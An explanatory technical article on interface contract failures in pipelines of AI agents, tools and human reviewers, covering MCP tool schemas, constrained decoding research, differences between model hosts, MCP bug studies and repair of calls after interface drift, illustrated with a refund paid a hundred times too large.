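# Interface Contract Failures in Pipelines of AI Agents, Tools and People

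## What an interface contract contains and how boundaries fail

An interface contract, written or unwritten, is what two connected parts of a system may assume about each other and must deliver to each other. The idea comes from software engineering, where programmers needed to describe how separately built pieces of code depend on one another. It matters again because developers now combine language models, ordinary software and human reviewers in one system, often using components from different makers. Such a system can fail even when every part works as intended, because two parts can interpret what passes between them differently.

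### Agents, tools and the messages between them

A large language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a program that puts such a model in a loop with the outside world. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical loop in which the agent receives a task in words, writes a plan, acts through its tools, observes the outcome, and plans again if necessary.

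A model acts by making tool calls, which are requests to software written in an agreed text format. The program around the model runs the requested function and adds the result to the model's input. The model has no direct access to a bank account or database, so what happens to either depends on how the software interprets the request.

The agreed format is usually JSON, a plain-text notation for named fields and their values, such as `{"amount": 45}`. A schema is a machine-readable description of a message's fields, types and permitted values, usually written in a language called JSON Schema. It might require a field called `amount` whose value is a number no lower than zero. A program called a validator can then check any message against the schema without information about what the message is for.

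Developers also need shared protocols, which are rules for the format, sequence and meaning of messages. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how an agent finds and calls tools. A server sends a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, and the agent's software sends back calls in a matching format. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*), and a major revision followed on 28 July 2026. A2A (agent-to-agent) standardises messages between agents. Google released it in 2025 so that agents from different providers could work on a task together (Yang, Chai and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of AI Agent Protocols*).

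A handoff is the transfer of a task, with its context and the responsibility for it, from one component to another. A component is any part of the pipeline, including a person, that receives something and passes something on. In a human review step, the pipeline stops until a person approves, changes or refuses what an agent proposes. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the MCP specification on tool calls, recommends that a person always be able to deny a call. A boundary exists wherever one component's output becomes another's input, and each boundary has some sort of interface contract.

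### A refund that is a hundred times too large

Take an online shop that handles complaints with four components. An intake agent reads the customer's complaint and writes a summary of the case. A pricing agent computes the refund. A member of staff approves it, and a payment tool sends the money. Leaving out the fields for the order and the customer, the tool's published description looks like this:

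```json
{
  "name": "pay_refund",
  "description": "Send a refund to the customer",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "amount": { "type": "number" } },
    "required": ["amount"]
  }
}
```

The shop owes a customer $45. Its order database stores prices in cents, so the pricing agent also works in cents and writes `{"amount": 4500}`. The payment tool came from a supplier whose software works in dollars. The validator finds a number in the required field and passes the message. The approver sees that the customer deserves a refund and agrees to it, and the customer receives $4,500.

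It is hard to say which component is broken. The pricing agent got the sum right, and the tool paid exactly the figure in the message. (A mismatch of units between two engineering teams also led to the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999.)

Real tool descriptions have the same gap. A sample weather tool in the Model Context Protocol specification returns a field called `temperature`, declared only as a number. The unit appears only in the accompanying description, "Temperature in celsius". Another sample tool on the same page reports the temperature in New York as 72°F. If a program copied that 72 into the first tool's field, the message would be valid but would report 72°C. A good language model will often use the description to convert the value correctly. But validation doesn't cover the description, so nothing checks whether the model converted the value.

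### Connections as assumptions

In *The Secret History of Information Hiding*, the software engineer David Parnas (2002) recalls encountering this problem during a year at Philips in the Netherlands that began in 1969. Over lunch, a colleague who was writing a compiler asked the database expert what opening a file really meant. The expert took a napkin and drew the layout of a control block, a record that the system keeps about the file. The compiler team put the napkin in a binder and made copies. The layout later changed, but nobody updated the napkin. When the company joined the two products, they did not work properly, and it took some time to find out why.

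Parnas defines the connections between modules as "the assumptions which the modules make about each other". He first published this idea in a 1971 conference paper, *Information Distribution Aspects of Design Methodology*, and restated it in a talk in the mid-1970s. Many programmers thought of the connections as which routine calls which, with what parameters and what shared data. Parnas, in *Methods for the Multi-Person Construction of Multi-Version Programs*, calls that view "a highly dangerous oversimplification". Because modules depend on assumptions about each other, a programmer can safely change one only in ways that violate none of the assumptions built into the others. For the same reason, anyone who wants to prove a system correct should list what each module guarantees and what it expects of the rest. Assume-guarantee contracts later made this idea formal.

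In the autumn of 1971 Parnas divided a small indexing program into five modules and asked 20 students to write four versions of each, working only from specifications. This would have given 4⁵ = 1,024 possible programs, but five students' modules failed to meet the specification, which left 192 combinations. Testers tried 25 of these, and all of them ran ("eventually", according to the 2002 account). This is decent evidence that strangers can build parts that fit together from a written contract alone, though the program was small enough for undergraduates to finish in a term.

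Larger systems are harder, partly because people come to rely on behaviour that nobody promised. A developer of Hadoop, software for storing very large files, gave an example in a comment on *Information distribution aspects of design methodology* (2016), a blog summary of the 1971 paper. Hadoop's file-writing code happened to be safe for several threads to use at once, although the Java specification did not require this. HBase, a database that runs on top of Hadoop, depended on that safety and broke when a new encryption feature behaved differently. The Hadoop developers decided that the accidental behaviour was now part of the contract and changed the encryption code to match. Agents presumably come to depend on unpromised behaviour in the same way, since a model draws on everything in its input, including patterns in earlier tool results that no tool maker intended to keep.

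*Applying “Design by Contract”* (Meyer, 1992) sets out the explicit clauses of a software contract, starting from the example of a Paris courier service. The client must provide a package of at most 5 kilograms, no more than 2 metres in any dimension, and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours, but owes nothing if the package is too heavy or the client hasn't paid. In software, the client's side becomes a precondition, which must be true when the call arrives, and the supplier's side becomes a postcondition, which must be true when the routine finishes. A false precondition means a bug in the caller, and a false postcondition means a bug in the routine. Meyer also rules out hidden clauses, so a caller that satisfies every stated condition is entitled to the result.

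In the refund example, the payment tool's only written precondition on the amount is that it be a number. The requirement that it be in dollars was a hidden clause. The pricing agent sent a number and the tool paid the amount in the message, so neither side has a bug under the contract as written.

Meyer's advice against redundant checks applies less well when the caller is a language model. He wanted either the caller or the routine to be responsible for each condition, and opposed "defensive programming", in which both check it, because redundant checks add complexity and so more places for bugs. His approach works when the caller is a program whose author has read the conditions and can make sure the program always meets them, but a language model meets them only most of the time. The Model Context Protocol specification accordingly requires servers to validate all tool inputs, even if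 the caller has already checked them.

Unwritten clauses can also add a lot of work to a project even when everyone involved is competent. *Architectural Mismatch* (Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom, 1995) describes building a design environment called Aesop from four existing parts: a database, a toolkit for graphical interfaces and two communication mechanisms. All four had worked in several earlier projects, and the team had the source code. The team planned on six months and one person-year, but the job took two years and nearly five person-years, and the first prototype was sluggish and hard to maintain. Three of the parts had incompatible main loops for handling events. The database's locking was designed for tools that didn't cooperate, but Aesop's tools had to, so the team wrote its own transaction manager.

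Garlan and colleagues called this problem architectural mismatch. The parts embody conflicting assumptions about the system around them, and those assumptions are "almost always implicit". Their first remedy was to document the assumptions, which they thought would let designers find mismatches early but not remove them. Their evidence is one team's account of one project, so it shows how such failures happen but not how common they are. A follow-up, *Architectural Mismatch* (Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom, 2009), found that common platforms had helped to prevent some mismatches, but that the problem persisted and there were four new challenges. Components had to determine how far to trust each other, and some systems had to change their parts while running. Existing systems also had to take in new parts and standards over their lifetimes, and moving an established system to a new platform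 could cost nearly as much as building it had. Agent pipelines clearly face the first two challenges, because an agent may read text from strangers and an MCP server may change its list of tools.

### Six kinds of assumption

*From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (Wang, Mei et al., 2026) proposes that a contract for agents should specify input and output schemas, constraints, validation rules, side effects and failure modes. It argues that people can infer missing context and recover from ambiguity, but that the same gaps become major causes of failure for autonomous agents. The paper does not measure this difference, and it probably understates how much a capable model can infer. Its list has no separate entries for who may request an action or what someone has already checked, which both matter once a pipeline includes people and moves money. Assumptions fall into six kinds, based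 on what the two sides have to agree on.

| Kind | What the two sides must agree on | An example of failure in the refund pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Fields and types | The pricing agent writes "forty-five dollars" where the tool needs a number |
| Meaning | Units, identities, definitions | The pricing agent means cents and the tool pays dollars |
| Order | What must come first | The payment call goes out before the approval comes in |
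| Effects | What changes, and whether repeating is safe | An agent repeats a call that seemed to fail, and the tool pays twice |
| Authority | Who may act | The intake agent treats a customer's demand for $500 as an instruction from the shop |
| Evidence | What has been checked | The approver checked only that the customer deserved a refund, and the tool's makers took approval to cover the amount |

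One event can involve several kinds at once. An approval has to arrive before the payment (order), come from someone entitled to give it (authority), and cover what the next component relies on (evidence). The $4,500 refund began as a disagreement about meaning but reached the customer because of a second disagreement, about evidence. The error would have been obvious if the approver had compared the figure in the payment message with the order price.

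### Why small error rates matter

A pipeline usually needs every step to go right. If each of *n* steps is right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, the whole run is right with probability *p*ⁿ. Ten steps at 95% give 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, so about four runs in ten contain a mistake. At 99% per step, about 90% of runs are right. For 95% of ten-step runs to be right, each step would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

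In most pipelines, though, errors aren't independent. Without independence, ten steps that are each 95% reliable could leave anywhere from 50% to 95% of runs free of mistakes. The figure is 95% if the errors all fall in the same runs, perhaps because the same muddled complaints cause every component to fail, and 50% if no two errors ever fall in the same run. The 60% figure is useful for showing how quickly reliability can fall, but it is a bad forecast for any particular system.

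Errors are not independent, mainly because later components reuse earlier mistakes. Suppose the intake agent records the wrong order number. The pricing agent looks up that order and computes a correct refund for it. The approver compares the refund with the intake agent's summary and finds that they agree. Even if the pricing agent scored 95% in tests with correct inputs, that score is little help in predicting whether the refund is right in this case. An error at the second of ten steps can make all eight later outputs wrong, even if each is a reasonable response to its input.

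Relying on a shared summary weakens checks in particular. A reviewer who checks the original order and catches 90% of wrong refunds cuts a 5% error rate to 0.5%, but one who works from the same summary as the pricing agent will miss nearly every error that began in the summary, however careful they are.

Feedback can make a pipeline more reliable than the multiplication suggests. Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool can return an error for a date in the wrong format or a value out of range, and the model can correct its call and try again. But this kind of recovery depends on something producing an error message. In the refund case nothing does, and the payment tool reports success.

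Multiplying the reliabilities also leaves out mistakes at the boundaries between steps. If all four components of the refund pipeline work perfectly by their own specifications, the product of their reliabilities is 100%, but every refund is still a hundred times too large. Testing the components separately would not reveal this, because the pricing team would write its tests in cents and the payment supplier would write its tests in dollars.

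## What a schema guarantees about a tool call

The payment tool's schema was the only automatic check on the $4,500 refund, and the message passed it. A stricter schema would have stopped some versions of the mistake. How many depends on what the schema contains and which programs enforce it, because programs can apply a schema before, while or after the model writes a call.

### From description to running tool

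The software that hosts a model uses a chat template to turn each tool's name, description and schema into text in the model's prompt. The template is a small program that arranges messages and tools in the layout used in the model's training. *What Do Models See?*, an online atlas of these templates, compares what different models receive for the same tool and records which schema features each template keeps.

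Features can also disappear earlier. In *Measuring tool input schema fidelity*, Hungerford (2026) tested fields whose options have both a stored value and a display title. The stored values were lost in Google's interface for declaring functions, and two Gemini 3.1 models returned the titles instead. *Provider quirks*, the documentation of a small library called toolschema that converts tool definitions, describes a deliberate change. It moves limits on numbers and text into a field's written description for Anthropic's models, because their tool format is less expressive for some keywords. The model can then read a maximum of 500 as advice, but nothing enforces it while the model writes.

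The model then writes the call, usually after a marker that sets it apart from ordinary text. A parser looks for the marker and extracts the tool's name and arguments. The validator then rejects the arguments or lets the tool run. Since July 2026 MCP has allowed the full vocabulary of the 2020-12 version of JSON Schema in tool inputs, but Hungerford found that neither the TypeScript nor the Python development kit validated it faithfully until the developer added a separate validator.

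### Blocking the tokens that would break the schema

Constrained decoding prevents the model from writing an invalid call, whereas a validator can only reject the call after the model has written it.

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a short piece of text such as a word, a few digits or a bracket. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the hosting software draws one. Under constrained decoding, the software first compiles the schema into a grammar that determines which tokens may follow any partly written message. It then blocks the forbidden tokens, rescales the probabilities of the others so that they add up to one, and draws from those. If *p*(*x*) is the model's probability for token *x*, and *Z* is the total probability of all permitted tokens, the new probability is

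*p*′(*x*) = *p*(*x*) / *Z* if the grammar permits *x*, and 0 if it does not.

Suppose the pricing agent has just written `{"amount": `. It gives probability 0.60 to a quotation mark, which would begin the text "forty-five dollars", 0.30 to `45` and 0.10 to `4500`. The schema requires a number, which rules out the quotation mark, so *Z* is 0.40. The probabilities become 0.75 for `45` and 0.25 for `4500`. The agent is now certain to write a number, but the odds are still three to one in favor of the right number over the wrong one.

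The procedure guarantees the message's form because the text after every step is the beginning of some valid message, and the software lets the model stop only when the message is complete. The guarantee fails if a length limit cuts the message off, and it covers only the schema keywords that the decoder supports.

Token-by-token blocking also distorts the model's choices. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) calls it myopic because it checks each token without accounting for what is likely to follow. For example, a currency field might permit only `USD` and `EUR`. The model has a 90% chance of starting with `US` and a 10% chance of writing `EUR`, but after `US` it would almost always continue with "cents" and would write `D` only 1% of the time. If a developer let the model write freely and discarded every invalid answer, about 92% of the remaining answers would be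 `EUR` (0.1 against 0.9 × 0.01). Blocking token by token instead gives `USD` 90% of the time. Both methods remove the word "cents", which was the only sign that the agent was using a different unit.

The slowdown is now modest. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) measured it at a factor of 1.05 to 1.27 on vLLM, a widely used program for running open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download).

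### Valid calls and correct calls

The effect of constrained decoding is clearest in small models, because they often get the form wrong. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, including filling in nested records, reading receipts and writing function calls. Each model ran first without constraints and then with each of two constrained decoders. Without constraints, two models failed to produce schema-valid output on three tasks (78.6% valid), two failed on one task (92.9% valid), and the fifth had no failures. With either decoder, all five models produced schema-valid output on every task.

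Content scores also improved where formatting had been the only problem. On a receipt task, two models scored zero because they wrote prices as text ("4.98" in quotation marks, or with a dollar sign). Both scored full marks once the decoder forced a number. Across all tasks, the content score of the one-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 0.771 to 0.986 with the better decoder.

The schema did not prevent misunderstandings of the task. Chavan asked the models to search the web and then send an email. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote only the search call in all three conditions, and the output was valid because the schema required at least one call. A schema that required two calls would have forced the model to write a second, but perhaps not a useful one. Under one decoder, the small Llama model wrote both calls and received full marks, although the body of its email read "1. 2.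 3. 4. 5."

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) is a more standard test. Its checker compares the function and arguments in a model's call with the expected ones, without running the function. Verma tested each model on simple Python functions from version 4 of the benchmark, in five runs of 40 items.

| Model | Valid form, free | Valid form, constrained | Correct call, free | Correct call, constrained |
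|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5% | 100% | 52.0% | 57.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 55.5% | 55.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 54.5% | 54.5% |

Two of the models already wrote valid calls every time, and the schema did not improve their results. Qwen's rate of valid calls rose by 15.5 points, but its rate of correct calls rose by only 5.5, probably because some of its malformed calls had been right in substance. Nearly half of the three models' valid calls were wrong. Larger current models presumably choose functions and arguments much better than these, but that improvement won't come from the schema.

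Constrained decoding can raise accuracy a lot when a model's unconstrained output is badly broken. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) studies models that fill in several positions of a text at once. Blocking invalid tokens at each position separately isn't enough for these models. For example, "1." and ".1" are both valid numbers, but choosing each character independently could produce "..". The paper's method draws all the positions jointly from the valid sequences. On BFCL-Live, another part of the benchmark, it raised Dream-7B's accuracy from 63.9% to 71.5% when the model always took its most probable output. With random sampling, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 69.0%, because the unconstrained model had mostly collapsed. This fits the other results if constrained decoding mainly fixes answers that a model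 had nearly right.

### Declining to call a tool

Sometimes the correct call is none. A customer who only asks where a parcel is should not set off a refund. Verma also tested requests for which no available function was suitable. Qwen3-8B correctly declined 91.5% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 79.0%, but Mistral-7B managed only 46.0%, although its score for correct calls was almost the same as Llama's. (A fourth model scored 97.5%, but only because the parser could not read its call format and counted its calls as refusals. Verma excluded it.)

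Constrained decoding can make models less likely to decline to call a tool. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Janghoon Lee (2026) gave Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters 200 requests in two versions. One version came with a list of ten tools that included the right one. In the other, the right tool was missing from the list, so the correct answer was "None". The constrained decoder permitted the ten names and "None", so a model could always decline.

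In English, the share of correct refusals still fell by 29.5 points for the smallest model, 26.5 for the middle one and 8.8 for the largest. In Korean, it fell significantly only for the middle model, by 24.5 points. The models chose the right tool more often in all six cases, by 10 to 63 points. Averaged over both kinds of request, constraining the models raised accuracy by 7.7 points. That change is worthwhile if a needless call does no more harm than a missed one, but a needless call to a tool that sends money plainly does more.

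Janghoon Lee separated the effect of the grammar from the effect of a short answer by adding a condition in which the model wrote freely but had to stop after one line. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping early lowered the rate of correct refusals by 20.0 points and the grammar then raised it by 19.5, so a before-and-after comparison would have shown almost no change. Across the main experiment, the grammar turned 698 wrong answers into correct refusals. In 545 of those cases the earlier output had contained no readable answer, so the grammar seems mostly to have repaired broken output rather than improved the models' judgment.

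A schema for an agent's final answer can prevent the agent from calling tools at all. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, traced such a failure in a production system. The models opened a tool call with a tag that begins with an angle bracket, but the decoder enforced the final answer's JSON schema from the first token, so the models could not produce the tag. They went on producing schema-valid answers without looking anything up. In the refund pipeline, a pricing agent with this fault would presumably make up the order price. Li and colleagues tested a remedy that runs the tools first without the schema, then applies the schema only to the final answer.

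### The constraint tax

A rigid format may also make a model less accurate. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) defines the tax as the accuracy a model loses on the same problems when a decoder enforces a structure. Ray tested three models, with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, on 1,000 synthetic problems each. When the prompt merely asked for JSON, 61.5% of outputs were valid and 19.7% of answers were right. Using a decoder to enforce a schema with room only for the answer made all outputs valid but lowered accuracy to 11.0%.

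For a program that needs usable output, this was a smaller loss than it looks, because many of the right answers in the first condition were in malformed JSON. The share of outputs that a program could use fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%. But the share that were valid and wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%, so a validator would have caught many of the failures in the first condition and almost none in the second.

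Ray's calendar test comes closer to a real tool call. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had to turn 200 requests into calls that schedule a meeting. Its calls were always valid, with or without the constrained decoder, but enforcing the schema cut the share of correct calls from 91.5% to 48.0%. One request for a 30-minute meeting became a valid call for 180 minutes. Of the 104 incorrect calls under the schema, 102 were wrong only in the duration. Such concentrated errors look more like a quirk of this model and decoder than a general shortage of capacity, so the 43.5-point drop is a poor estimate of the loss elsewhere. One of the three models in the main test became more accurate under the schema.

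Larger models' scores fall less on average, but researchers disagree about whether the drop comes mainly from asking for a format or from enforcing it. Lee and colleagues tested six open-weight models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, science and logic puzzles. Asking for a format in the prompt lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered them by about 1.6 more. Verma found nearly the reverse on 200 school-level mathematics problems. The effect of asking for JSON ranged from a 5.7-point gain in accuracy to a 3.4-point loss, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B.

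Both experiments tested Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off. Asking for JSON lowered its score by 9.1 points on the competition mathematics that Lee and colleagues used, but a similar request raised its score by 4.2 points on Verma's easier problems. The loss therefore isn't a fixed property of a model. Part of the gap may arise because harder problems need more written working, which a format can displace. The measurements are also easy to get wrong. Verma's first run gave an apparent effect of 27 points because reasoning mode was on and a length limit cut the answers short.

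Letting a model reason before it formats its answer removes most of the loss. Lee and colleagues let models answer freely, then used a second call to convert the answer to the required format. This significantly improved results in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and worsened them in 2, compared with answering directly in the format. Turning on reasoning mode improved 43 but worsened 11. The two-call method roughly doubles the number of tokens, and it only partly recovered writing quality. Putting a reasoning field before the answer in the schema uses fewer tokens. In a small study by Ray, this raised accuracy from 26.8% to 36.5%, and formatting the answer in a separate step raised it to 40.7%.

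Newer commercial models showed little or no tax. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did slightly better with enforced JSON than without any format. GPT-5.4 nano also handled JSON, but its mathematics score fell by 59.4 points when a grammar forced it to write XML, a format its developers had probably trained it on less. All three were their makers' small models, and stronger ones have since replaced them, so a developer who uses a current leading model with JSON can probably ignore the tax. It still matters for small models that run on phones and local machines.

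Lee and colleagues warn against extending their results to function calling, where a constraint determines which answers are possible as well as how they are formatted. One comparison suggests that the call format itself used to affect accuracy there. *Natural Language Tools* (2025) let ten models name their chosen tools in plain language instead of JSON and found that accuracy rose from 69.1% to 87.5%, with larger gains for open-weight models (26.1 points) than for closed ones (10.6).

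### The same model on different hosts

Anyone may run an open-weight model, but each host has to supply its own template, decoder and parser. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* measures the consequences for Kimi K2, a model that this Chinese company publishes. It sends 4,000 requests to each host and counts how many of the resulting tool calls fit their schemas. It also computes an agreement score (F1) for whether the host's model called a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's own service. These are some of the results of 15 November 2025 for one version of K2:

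| Host or serving program | Tool calls | Valid under schema | Agreement on when to call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% | reference |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 100% | at least 80% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 76.0% | at least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 72.0% | at least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.5% | 50.6% |

Groq's calls were all valid, but Groq too often made them on different requests than Moonshot AI's service did. Moonshot competes with these hosts and uses its own service as the standard, so the last column measures similarity to that service, not correctness. Even Moonshot's own service, run repeatedly, agreed with the reference only about 84% of the time. The differences in validity don't depend on that standard, and they are large for hosts that nominally serve the same model.

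vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* explains how they can arise. An engineer ran the same K2 model on vLLM and at first got 218 valid tool calls, against almost 1,300 on Moonshot's service. There were three causes:

- K2's template needed a setting that adds the marker for the start of the model's turn. vLLM deliberately passes on only the settings that a template function declares by name, as a security measure, and K2's function did not name this one. Without the marker, the model tended to continue the conversation as plain text.
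- vLLM converted empty messages into a list, but the template expected text and printed the list's code into the prompt.
- K2's format for call identifiers was `functions.search:2`. When the model wrote `search:2`, usually in imitation of an earlier message, vLLM's parser failed and discarded the whole call.

None of this was a fault in the model's parameters, and each piece of software did what its makers intended. After the fixes, 1,007 of 1,325 calls were valid. Many of the remaining failures were calls to tools that appeared earlier in the conversation but not in the current request. Moonshot's service prevents these calls with a constrained decoder, which partly explains its perfect score.

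Moonshot has since replaced the test with a broader one. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which announced the new test, traced many complaints about an earlier model to wrong sampling settings but also found widespread differences between hosts. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) likewise concluded that a model's name "is not a sufficient operational unit".

More recent models show the same pattern with particular schema features. Hungerford gave 24 models six tools that used harder parts of JSON Schema and ran 20 trials of each pairing. On the tool that tested lists of permitted values, gpt-oss-120b followed the schema in every trial on two hosts and in none on three others. Kimi K3 followed a schema for a fixed-length list in every trial on Together, but Moonshot's own service rejected that schema. Most of the leading models handled nearly everything their hosts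 accepted.

### Stricter schemas for the refund

The refund tool's supplier could tighten its schema in several ways. Suppose the shop never refunds more than $500.

| Change | Effect on the $45 refund sent as 4500 | A wrong message that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Add a required `currency` field that permits only `USD` | Passes once the agent adds `USD`, and the tool pays $4,500 | The same message, since cents are also US currency |
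| Replace `amount` with a whole number called `amount_cents`, and convert it inside the tool | The tool correctly pays $45 | `45` from an agent that works in dollars, which pays 45 cents |
| Keep `amount` in dollars and add a maximum of 500 | The validator rejects it | `400` for a $4 refund, which pays $400 |

The currency field would stop a payment in euros but not this error. The maximum stops it only for refunds above $5, because smaller refunds are still within the limit when multiplied by 100.

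Renaming the field works best here, mostly because the model reads the name before it writes the number. The validator helps a little, since a whole-number field rejects a dollar amount such as 45.50. The supplier must also change the tool's code to divide by 100, or the tool will treat cents as dollars. Any caller that still sends `amount` will now fail, which is a problem when the tool is already in use.

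It also matters whether the software enforces the limit while the agent is writing the call or afterward. If the agent writes 4500 and a validator rejects it, the error message gives the agent a chance to notice the wrong unit. A constrained decoder with a maximum of 500 would let the agent write `450` and then block the last zero, which would probably produce a valid request for $450 and no error. A validator on the payment server is safer for such limits, and it also works when the model's host has turned the maximum into descriptive text.

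Even with all of these changes, and the maximum restated as 50,000 cents, the schema accepts 5400 when the shop owes 4500. It also accepts the right amount for the wrong order. Catching either error requires a rule that compares the message with the order record, which a schema for a single message can't express.

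## Tool interfaces that are faulty or change after deployment

A schema helps only if it matches the tool that is running. Some published interfaces are wrong from the first release, and others become wrong later because the tool's maker changes the tool or the host's maker changes what the host accepts.

### Interfaces that were wrong from the start

Most of the evidence on faulty interfaces comes from bug reports. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) starts from 279 public code repositories that contain an MCP server. Of 3,282 closed bug reports, 407 concerned MCP itself, and 383 of those had an identifiable cause. These 383 received 419 labels because some described two faults. Only 5.3% of the labels were for ordinary programming mistakes. Most of the others involved a boundary: 31.7% of all labels concerned the server's tools, 28.6%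 its connection to the host, and 27.5% the environment in which it ran.

Faults in the tool interface were a smaller group. Fourteen labels were for mismatches between a declared parameter schema and the inputs received, 7 for mismatched or outdated function signatures, and 19 for tools that developers had registered wrongly or that clients could not find. Together these 40 labels make up just under 10% of the total. In a survey of 41 practitioners, only 27% had encountered a discovery or registration fault, but 32% of the severity ratings for it were "critical", the highest share for any fault.

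In one of these bugs, a server's tools required their arguments inside a wrapper object called `params`. Clients couldn't parse the wrapper, so calls failed with an "invalid type" error. The payment tool would have the same fault if its schema required `{"params": {"amount": 45}}` and the shop's software could only send `{"amount": 45}`.

A later study, *Repairing Model Context Protocol Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026), examined how developers fixed such bugs. It found verified fixes for 221 of the 407 reports and could classify 197 of them. Of these, 29 (14.7%) were fixes to tool schemas or discovery. The most common of the 60 repair patterns, with 15 fixes, was correcting a tool's signature (the declared names, types and structure of its inputs). One schema declared that an argument was a list but didn't define what the list contained, so the developers added the definition.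 The median fix to a schema or to discovery changed 77 lines in three files, compared with 12 lines in one file for documentation. This is probably because the schema, the code that registers the tool and the function that runs it all have to agree.

Both studies use the same reports from fairly popular Python projects, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Only one of the 197 fixes clarified a tool's description, but faults that produce an error message are more likely to appear in bug reports. The payment tool reported the $4,500 refund as a success, so probably nobody would file a bug report until someone reconciled the accounts. Interface faults that concern meaning are therefore likely to be more common than these counts suggest.

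Automated repair works fairly well when the repairing agent has a test to work against. On 60 other real MCP bugs, an agent built on the small model GPT-5.4-mini fixed 34 at the first attempt and 41 within three, compared with 18 and 26 for a simpler agent using the same model. The first agent had tools for inspecting MCP servers, and it could also submit up to eight candidate fixes per attempt to the benchmark's test and read the output. The comparison doesn't show how much each advantage contributed, and a maintainer who has only a bug report wouldn't have the test.

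### Three kinds of drift

An interface can also break without any change to the tool. In another of the reports, a host update made every tool schema on a server fail because the host no longer accepted fields that could hold one of several types of object.

More often the tool's maker changes something. Interface drift is a change after deployment in how a tool appears to the model, while the tool's function stays the same. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, write an interface as *I* = (*d*, *s*, *C*), where *d* is the description, *s* the schema and *C* the set of tools that the model can choose from. Each part can drift separately:

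- **Description drift:** the payment tool's description still contains an example with the field `amount` after the supplier has renamed that field.
- **Schema drift:** the supplier renames `amount` to `refund_amount`.
- **Candidate-set drift:** the supplier adds a tool called `issue_credit`, with the description "Send a credit to the customer", next to `pay_refund`.

Changing `amount` from dollars to cents would not count as drift in this sense, because the tool would do something different with the same number.

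### Validating and repairing a call

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested a program called SchemaShield-Lite, which sits between the model and its tools and needs no retraining. It works in three steps:

1. The model writes a call, and a validator checks the tool name, the required fields and the structure of the arguments. A valid call goes ahead unchanged.
2. If the call names no tool, the program asks the model to try again with the visible tools.
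3. Once there is a tool name, the model gets one chance to repair an invalid call. It receives the task, the faulty call, the validator's list of errors and a short card with the tool's name, description, required fields and their types. Where the host allows it, the program forces the model to call that tool.

If the pricing agent sends `{"amount": 45}` after the supplier's change, the validator reports that `refund_amount` is missing, and the agent can then send `{"refund_amount": 45}`.

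The main tests used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model. On DICE-300, a set of 300 requests taken from conversations between several people, repair raised accuracy under drift from 71.7% to 81.3%. On BFCL-200, a sample from the Berkeley leaderboard with more aggressive drift, it raised accuracy from 58.0% to 80.5%. A second attempt alone doesn't explain this, as a separate set of runs showed:

| Test | After drift | Same prompt again | Told the call was invalid, with tool names | SchemaShield-Lite |
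|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE-300 | 71.3% | 72.7% | 75.3% | 81.3% |
| BFCL-200 | 59.0% | 61.0% | 62.5% | 79.5% |

In the main runs, repair fixed 19 of the 22 failures caused by drift on DICE-300 and 33 of 45 on BFCL-200. The rest of the gain, 10 requests on DICE-300 and 12 on BFCL-200, came from requests the model had already got wrong before the drift. Repair broke no correct calls, which the design nearly guarantees because the program only repairs calls that the validator has rejected. Repair used about a third more tokens on DICE-300 and nearly 50% more on BFCL-200.

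The cards may be more useful before the first call than during repair. In another experiment, showing them to the model at the start gave 81.0% accuracy on drifted BFCL-200 with no repair, compared with 64.0% without them.

Distractor tools lowered accuracy the most. On DICE-300, one added tool lowered it by 4.7 points, description drift by 1.3 and schema drift by 0.7, each on its own, while all three together lowered it by 5.0. Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the growth of a tool list more closely than small edits to wording. That seems reasonable, but 4.7 points is only 14 requests. Each DICE-300 task also started with a single tool, so the added tool gave the model a choice it didn't have before.

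The validator could detect 20 of the 22 failures from drift on DICE-300 and all 45 on BFCL-200, so the model mostly wrote incomplete or malformed calls and rarely wrote a valid call to the wrong tool. A stronger model would presumably write fewer malformed calls, but if it chose `issue_credit` by mistake, its call would be valid and nothing would trigger a repair.

Results on other models varied. The larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B improved from 63.5% to 84.5% on BFCL-200. Llama-4-Scout started at the same score but reached only 66.5%, because it often failed to name a tool even when asked again. GPT-4o-mini, an older commercial model, lost only 2.5 points to drift. Current leading models probably lose little to changes this mild.

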